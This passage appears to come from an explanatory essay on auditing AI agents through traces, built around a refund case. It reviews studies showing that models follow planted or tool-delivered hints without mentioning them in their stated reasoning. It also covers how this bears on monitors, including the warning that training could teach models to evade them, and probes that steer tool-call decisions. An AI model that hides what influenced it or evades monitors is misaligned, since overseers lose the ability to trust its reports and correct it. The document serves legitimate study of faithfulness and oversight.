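There is little evidence on this. Bakish and colleagues took their idea from the tools engineers use to browse traces, but they tested it on models. Vineis and colleagues asked people to rate explanations, not to use them to find faults. The annotation times for Who&When and TRAIL show that the work is slow, but neither project compared a raw log with another view of the same run.

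Grouping the steps by agent raised Sonnet 4's score by 28 percentage points but Opus 5's by only 2.4. The benefit might vary among people too, and a graph that helps an accountant a great deal might do little for an experienced engineer. Researchers could test this by planting faults in a set of runs and giving some reviewers the raw logs and others the graphs. They would need to measure how often reviewers blame the wrong step as well as how fast they work, because a clear graph with one wrong edge could lead a reviewer to the wrong step faster.

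## What the trace does not show about the model's computation

The reviewer of the 480-dollar refund could not tell why the customer's sentence affected the model, and a more detailed log would not have helped her. The entry for the model call in "decide" already contains the full prompt, the model's version and its answer. The model performed billions of additions and multiplications for every token, none of which passed through the harness. Even a complete list of those calculations would not give a reason in a form people could read.

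Many models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought (CoT), before they answer. The harness can log this text, but the model wrote it, just as it wrote the answer. Many commercial models don't provide the original text, so the log can't contain it. The safety research group Redwood Research (2026) notes in *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work on* that Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and all the GPT and Gemini models it tested provide only a summary of their reasoning.

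### Explaining the system and explaining the model

The argument that a path through named nodes explains the system but not the model has four premises:

1. The trace records what enters and leaves each node, and the moves between nodes.
2. If a node holds a model call, its output comes from a computation inside the model, which the trace does not contain.
3. Different computations can produce the same output from the same input.
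4. The reasons a model gives are also output, so the trace does not show what produced them either.

The trace therefore explains how the system got from the claim to the payment, but not how the model got from the prompt to "eligible".

Premises 1 and 2 hold for any harness that only sends requests to a model and receives text. Premise 3 holds for a single recorded run, but replay can rule out some of the possible computations. A model whose answer depended only on the damage and one whose answer depended on the customer's sentence might both answer "eligible" to the recorded prompt, but they would respond differently if the prompt were replayed without that sentence.

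Premise 4 is weaker if the model wrote its reasons before its answer. A language model writes one token at a time, and each new token can depend on all the earlier ones, so written reasoning can affect the answer only if it comes before the answer. The refund model returned "eligible" and then its reason, so the words about damage did not cause the verdict, though they may correctly report what did. If the shop asked for the reason first, the reason could affect the answer.

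The early expert system MYCIN could not justify its rules, as Clancey complained, but the rule it printed was the one it had applied. A language model's stated reason may not be what produced its output, and researchers often overlook this. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought also treated them as a way to interpret the model, including 17 of the 27 papers on autonomous systems.

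The best reply to the argument is that many audits don't need an account of the model's computation. The trace and the shop's other records show whether a manager approved the refund, whether the required checks ran and whether the shop paid it only once. A node that looks up approvals would also work whatever happens inside the model. Companies audit human clerks in much the same way, without access to their thoughts.

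This reply is right about permissions and procedures, but some questions are about why the model made a decision. A bank that suspects its model marks down applicants from certain districts can't rule this out by showing that every step ran in order. A shop may also want to predict how its agent will treat a new kind of claim, which is easier if it knows what the model responds to.

### Behavioural and mechanistic faithfulness

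An explanation is faithful to the model if it matches what produced the model's output. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026), which studies models that drive cars, distinguishes two kinds of faithfulness. An observer can judge behavioural faithfulness from the recorded text and actions alone. Mechanistic faithfulness requires the model to reach its action through the written reasons, so that changing a reason changes the action to match.

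Suppose a fallen tree blocks the road. The model describes the scene, writes that the next lane is clear, decides to change lanes and plans a path. Foutter and colleagues check five pairs for consistency:

F = R(scene, description) × R(description, justification) × R(justification, decision) × R(decision, path) × R(justification, path).

Each R is 1 if the two items fit together and 0 if they don't, so a single mismatch makes F zero. A mechanistic test would instead overwrite the decision with "keep to this lane" and check whether the planned path stayed in the lane.

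Under these definitions, a mechanistically faithful model always has F = 1, but a model can also have F = 1 without being mechanistically faithful, if it computes its path directly from the camera image and generates a matching explanation alongside it. Mechanistic faithfulness is also defined very strictly. Each step must depend only on the one before it, so a careful driver who looked at the road again before turning would fail.

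The replay showed that the refund model's answer depended partly on the sentence about the manager, which the model's stated reason left out. That reason would still pass a behavioural check, because the customer described damage, the shop's policy covers damage, and "eligible" fits both.

### Planted hints

Researchers can test whether a model's stated reasoning leaves something out by planting an influence themselves. The usual design is:

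1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and note its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different option.
3. If the model switches to the hinted option, assume that the hint caused the switch.
4. Check whether the stated reasoning mentions the hint.

Anthropic ran the best-known version in 2025, using questions from two exam-style tests, MMLU and GPQA. It used six kinds of hint, such as an answer suggested by the user or what looked like leaked code for grading the test. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answer only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer. In a further experiment, training made models exploit hints more often, but they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

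*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) had already found low rates. It marked the correct answers to some example questions with a black square, then put a square next to an option in the real question. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which did not produce long reasoning, mentioned the square in 3% of the cases where it should have, while three reasoning models did so in 17% to 35%.

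Young repeated the Anthropic design on 12 models with openly available weights and found faithfulness rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. These rates depend heavily on the method used to judge the reasoning. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) applied three automatic methods to the same 10,276 cases in which a hint had changed the answer. A search for set phrases classified 74.4% as faithful, the same search backed up by three language models classified 82.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4 classified 69.7%. For hints in which someone suggested an answer, the last two methods gave 97.3% and 53.9%. Most of the reasoning mentioned the suggestion, but Sonnet often judged that the model had not presented it as a reason for its answer. Changing the method also moved one model from first place to seventh.

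#### Newer models

Anthropic later wrote that its recent models rarely used such hints, which made the test uninformative. Redwood Research checked this on thirty models, using an AI system to run experiments that people had designed. Every model still followed some incorrect hints, although newer Claude models did so less often than older ones. The GPT-5.6 models followed incorrect hints relatively often and rarely mentioned them. Redwood had only summaries of these models' reasoning, so the original reasoning may have mentioned hints that the summaries left out.

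Redwood Research also found that all thirty models acknowledged hints more often when the hint was wrong, by a median of 34 percentage points. Part of this difference arose because models sometimes corrected a wrong answer on a second try without needing the hint. Excluding questions where this happened reduced the difference to 19 points. The finding is somewhat encouraging for auditors, who mostly examine wrong decisions.

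Redwood could not reproduce Anthropic's figures for DeepSeek-R1. The model followed incorrect hints far less often than Anthropic had reported, and its reasoning seemed far more faithful. When Redwood used Claude 3 Opus, a model from nearer the time of the original study, to judge the reasoning, the faithfulness rate came close to Anthropic's. The 25% and 39% are therefore poor estimates of how often models in general omit an influence. There is much better evidence that models often omit influences, because every study found this.

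What a trace shows also depends on which outputs it records. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched for hint-related words in 10,506 cases where a model had followed a misleading hint. The words appeared in the reasoning but not in the visible answer in 55.4% of cases, and in neither in 11.8%. A log of only the answers would therefore have missed most of the acknowledgements of the hint.

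#### Hints that arrive through a tool

In most of these tests the hint was in the user's message, but the refund agent read the customer's sentence in the result of an order lookup. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, compared both placements on 15 open-weight models. They gave each model a question on which people disagree, such as a county's vote on resettling refugees, and a cue to the user's views. The same text appeared either in the user's message or in a tool result.

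They measured how often the answer took the user's side (the cue-following rate) and how often the reasoning behind such answers stated a decision to do so (the verbalised commitment rate). From these they calculated

unverbalised adoption = cue-following rate × (1 − verbalised commitment rate).

If 50 of 100 answers follow the cue and this is stated in the reasoning for 20 of them, the unverbalised adoption rate is 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.30.

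All 15 models stated the decision less often when the cue came from a tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points. They followed cues from tools slightly less often, but the share of cases in which they followed a cue without saying so was still 3 to 21 points higher. All 15 also disclosed cues less often when they had to infer them from raw emails or browsing history than when they were given a plain summary of the user's views.

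Instructions did not reliably help. Gema and colleagues told the models to name the source of every relevant piece of information and state how it shaped the answer. This narrowed the gap between the two routes on seven models and widened it on four. On four of those seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the models became less open about cues in the user's message. Telling the models that a monitoring system would read their reasoning changed little.

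They also had GPT-5.6-Luna read the transcripts of eight models and look for tailored answers, which it did with an AUC of 71% to 73%. Access to the reasoning raised the AUC by one or two points for cues in the user's message and made no detectable difference for cues from tools. The researchers had written the tool calls into the transcripts in advance, so the models never chose to look anything up. The test also concerned political sympathies, which are quite different from a refund policy. Still, it is the closest test to the refund case, and it suggests that an auditor should expect the model's reasoning not to mention text that a tool returned.

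#### Silence without deceit

*Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* suggests that a model may leave out a hint because mentioning it would not help with the task, and argues that such reasoning is often more than a story invented afterwards. The hint may push the model slightly towards one option at many points in its reasoning. In the refund case, the sentence about the manager might have led the model to read the evidence of damage more generously. The damage would then be part of the real reason for the decision, but the reader would still not know that the sentence about the manager had tipped it.

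### Tasks that need written reasoning

A model can use the hint "the answer is (A)" without writing anything down. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), by the evaluation group METR, tested what happens when a hint takes more work to use. Three models received mathematics questions that they could not solve, with one of 131 clues to the answer. Some clues gave the answer outright, while others required the model to do a calculation or solve a puzzle. The answers were whole numbers, which ruled out the lucky guesses that multiple-choice questions allow.

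METR counted a clue as needing written reasoning if the model gave the right answer a probability of 1% or less when it had to answer immediately. Among 21,272 runs with such clues, METR found only three in which the reasoning plausibly neither mentioned the clue nor showed the main steps of working it out.

METR's standard is more lenient than Anthropic's. Models often did the clue's arithmetic openly without saying that it came from a clue, and METR counted this as faithful. METR also used an unnatural prompt to make the models use the clues, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet otherwise ignored many of them. The result still matters for monitoring, because another model, which saw the question and the reasoning but not the clue, identified 99.3% of the runs that had used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the others.

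Dhoot (2026), in *LLM CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires*, found a similar pattern in 11 newer models. With simple hints, models silently chose the hinted option 3 to 38 percentage points more often than they did without a hint, and GPT-5.5 had the largest increase. With hints that required a calculation, the increase was at most 5 points. As Dhoot points out, the models may have ignored the harder hints because they could not work them out or did not try to, so the low figure doesn't prove that they tend to be open about using hints.

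Fewer tasks also need written reasoning as models improve. Claude Opus 4.8 could multiply multi-digit numbers without writing anything down, but most of the other models could not. Even when models could have used a hint silently, they concealed it less than 30% of the time. Dhoot warns that this openness could disappear if developers trained models in ways that rewarded evading monitors.

A model can use the sentence "a manager has approved this refund" as easily as the simplest hints, so METR's reassuring result doesn't apply to it. That result would apply better to an agent that had to plan a fraud over many steps.

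### Project Ariadne

Planted hints test whether reasoning omits an influence. Khanzadeh (2026), in *Project Ariadne*, tests whether the reasoning has any influence itself. The method takes a step from an agent's written reasoning, replaces it with a contradictory one, and lets the agent continue from there. A judge model then rates the similarity S between the original answer a and the new answer a*, from 0 to 1. The faithfulness score is

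φ = 1 − S(a, a*).

Khanzadeh counts a violation when the reasoning is substantially reversed but the answers are nearly the same. The agent used GPT-4o, the judge was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the altered step was always the first.

| Questions | Average score φ | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| science | 0.030 | 96% |
| general knowledge | 0.062 | 92% |
| mathematics | 0.329 | 20% |

Khanzadeh concludes that the reasoning about facts is "Reasoning Theater", and that the answers come from what the model already knew.

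The sample size is unclear. The description of the experiment gives 500 queries, but the discussion and conclusion refer to 30 traces, 76.7% of which had violations. If each trace had one verdict, the percentages in the table would require at least 40 traces (23 in science, 12 in general knowledge and 5 in mathematics). The difference between mathematics and the other categories may be real, but the exact percentages are unreliable.

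A more serious objection is that an agent can keep its answer because it corrects a false step in its reasoning. In one case, Khanzadeh made the agent start from the premise that humans have not caused global warming, and its final answer was nearly the same as before. If the agent then wrote that the premise was false and explained why, its answer followed from its written reasoning. Khanzadeh acknowledges that the agent often spots the contradiction and returns to its original view, but still counts these cases as violations. A fairer test would count only the runs in which the agent left the false step uncorrected and still gave the same answer.

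The objection also explains the result for mathematics. A model can identify a false statement about the climate from memory, but it may miss a wrong intermediate sum. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* raises a similar doubt about an older measure of how much answers depend on written reasoning. A model that can answer correctly without the written reasoning depends on it little, so the measure makes the model look unfaithful.

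The gap can lie between an agent's reasoning and its decision, even when its actions match that decision. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) found that agents in simulated social settings carried out their stated decisions but failed to draw the right conclusions from their own reasoning. A log of only the decisions and actions would not show this failure.

Designers can reduce the problem by having code draw the conclusion. In *Breaking the Chain* (2026), models first produced an intermediate structure and then an answer that should have followed from it. When a tool computed the answer from the structure instead, the mismatch between the two nearly vanished for all eight models. The refund model could fill in "days since delivery: 47" and "approval on record: none", and code could apply the policy to those values. The listed facts would then determine the verdict, although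 the model could still get them wrong.

### Looking inside the network

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., Anthropic, 2025) examines the internal calculations Claude 3.5 Haiku used to add 36 and 59. One calculation estimated that the sum was near 92, while another, running in parallel, used the final digits 6 and 9 to work out that the sum ended in 5. Together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model instead described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

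The model had probably learned to explain addition from texts people wrote, and had separately learned to add. Its explanation was a valid method that gave the right result, so nobody could have found the mismatch in a trace. The technique is also limited, because it replaces the network with a simplified copy that captures only part of the computation.

#### When does an agent decide to act?

In 2026, researchers applied similar methods to agents, mostly to the choice between calling a tool and answering directly. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to predict whether two small reasoning models would call a tool. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a network's activations (the numbers passing between its layers), and this one read them just before the model wrote its first word of reasoning. Its AUC was above 90% for both models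 on both test sets.

This alone does not show that the model had already decided, because a person who read only the question could often predict the tool call too. Esakkiraja and colleagues therefore changed the activations in the direction associated with calling a tool or with not calling one. At the strongest setting, this reversed the decision in 11% to 79% of cases, depending on the model, the test and the direction. A change in an unrelated direction reversed no decisions.

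The written reasoning often changed to support the new decision. One user asked an assistant to play "Baby Shark", but its only tool set the volume. Normally, the model explained that it could not play songs. With its activations altered, it reasoned that the user might want the volume tool and set the volume to 100. An auditor with only the trace would see a poor argument followed by a matching action, with no sign of the real cause. A shop's refund agent would not have its activations altered, but the experiment shows that a model can produce reasons for a decision that those reasons did not cause.

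Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, isolated such a direction more precisely. They wrote pairs of prompts that differed in one verb. Asked to "write" a function, the model Qwen3-8B called a tool, and asked to "discuss" it, the model answered in text. Let h be the activations at one layer, just before the first word of the answer. The average difference over 300 pairs is

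μ = mean(h for "write" − h for "discuss").

In new prompt pairs, adding μ to the activations for the "discuss" prompts always made the model call the tool, and subtracting it from those for the "write" prompts always prevented the call. The same μ had a weaker effect in long customer-service conversations with many tools, where subtracting it stopped 36.7% of the calls and adding it produced calls in 70% of the turns that would otherwise have had none. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect.

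They also found that the part of the harness's prompt that shows the format of a tool call was enough to make the model call a tool almost always by default, and that verbs such as "discuss" suppressed this tendency. A developer can test whether a different template makes an agent less likely to act without access to the model's activations.

#### What an auditor could use

In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026), who work at the bank Barclays, propose reading the model's internal activations as a regular part of monitoring. Their method splits the activations into thousands of features and uses some of them to predict, before each step, whether the agent needs a tool and how risky its next action, such as a trade, would be. A language model writes short labels for a few of these features.

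For the model GPT-OSS 20B, predictions of whether a step needed a tool were right 75.3% of the time. They flagged about three quarters of the cases in which the agent failed to make a necessary call. Risk predictions were right 90.3% of the time, but always predicting "low" would have scored 88.8%, because 876 of the 987 test actions were low-risk. The risk predictions correctly identified 49 of the 69 high-risk actions.

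The features are meant to give an auditor something to inspect, but their labels are vague. Those that most strongly predict that the agent needs a tool include "mathematical expressions, numbers" and "legal and formal language". Simpler probes without labelled features were more accurate on the main test set. Tatsat and Shater also showed that removing features changed the probe's prediction, but they acknowledge that they did not test whether it changed what the agent did. An auditor can use the probe's readings as a warning before the agent acts, but not yet as an explanation of the action.

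All these methods need access to the model's activations, which a shop that rents its model from a provider doesn't have. The provider could run the analysis, but the shop would have to trust the result or have it checked. Most of the published work also concerns the simple choice of whether to call a tool. Judging whether a customer deserves a refund involves more information and more possible reasons.

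### The stated reason in the refund case

The model gave damage to the item as its reason for answering "eligible". The evidence about that reason could come from three sources.

| Question | Trace | Replay | Internal analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the model receive and return? | shows both | not needed | not needed |
| Did the customer's sentence affect the answer? | cannot tell | estimates how much | might show how |
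| Did the damage affect the answer? | cannot tell | estimates how much | might show how |
| Did the written reason help to produce the answer? | no, because it came afterwards | could test a reason written first, by altering it | might show whether the answer was already settled |
| Why did the model rely on the sentence? | cannot tell | can narrow it down by varying the wording | might identify part of the mechanism |

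In the earlier replay, the model answered "eligible" in 17 of 20 runs with the sentence and in 4 of 20 without it. Suppose the reviewer restores the sentence but replaces the description and photographs of the damage with those of an intact item, and the model answers "eligible" in 6 of 20 runs. In that case, the damage also affected the answer, and the stated reason was true but incomplete. This fits the shop's policy, which requires both damage and a manager's approval for a late refund.

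She can also use the replays as a planted-hint test of the shop's own agent. Suppose the manager appears in the reason in only 3 of the 17 "eligible" runs that included the sentence. By the earlier calculation, the sentence made the difference in at least 76% of such runs, or about 13 of the 17. So in about ten or more runs, the sentence made the difference but did not appear in the reason. This figure is better evidence about the shop's agent than any published rate for another model.

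The model may have accepted the sentence as a real approval and applied the rule for late claims, or the sentence may have made it more lenient in general. To help tell which, she could replace the sentence with a friendly remark that mentions no approval and replay the step. If the model still often answered "eligible", general leniency would be the better explanation. The distinction matters for the repair because a node that looks up approvals would stop false claims about managers, but it would not stop a lenient model from accepting an undamaged item.
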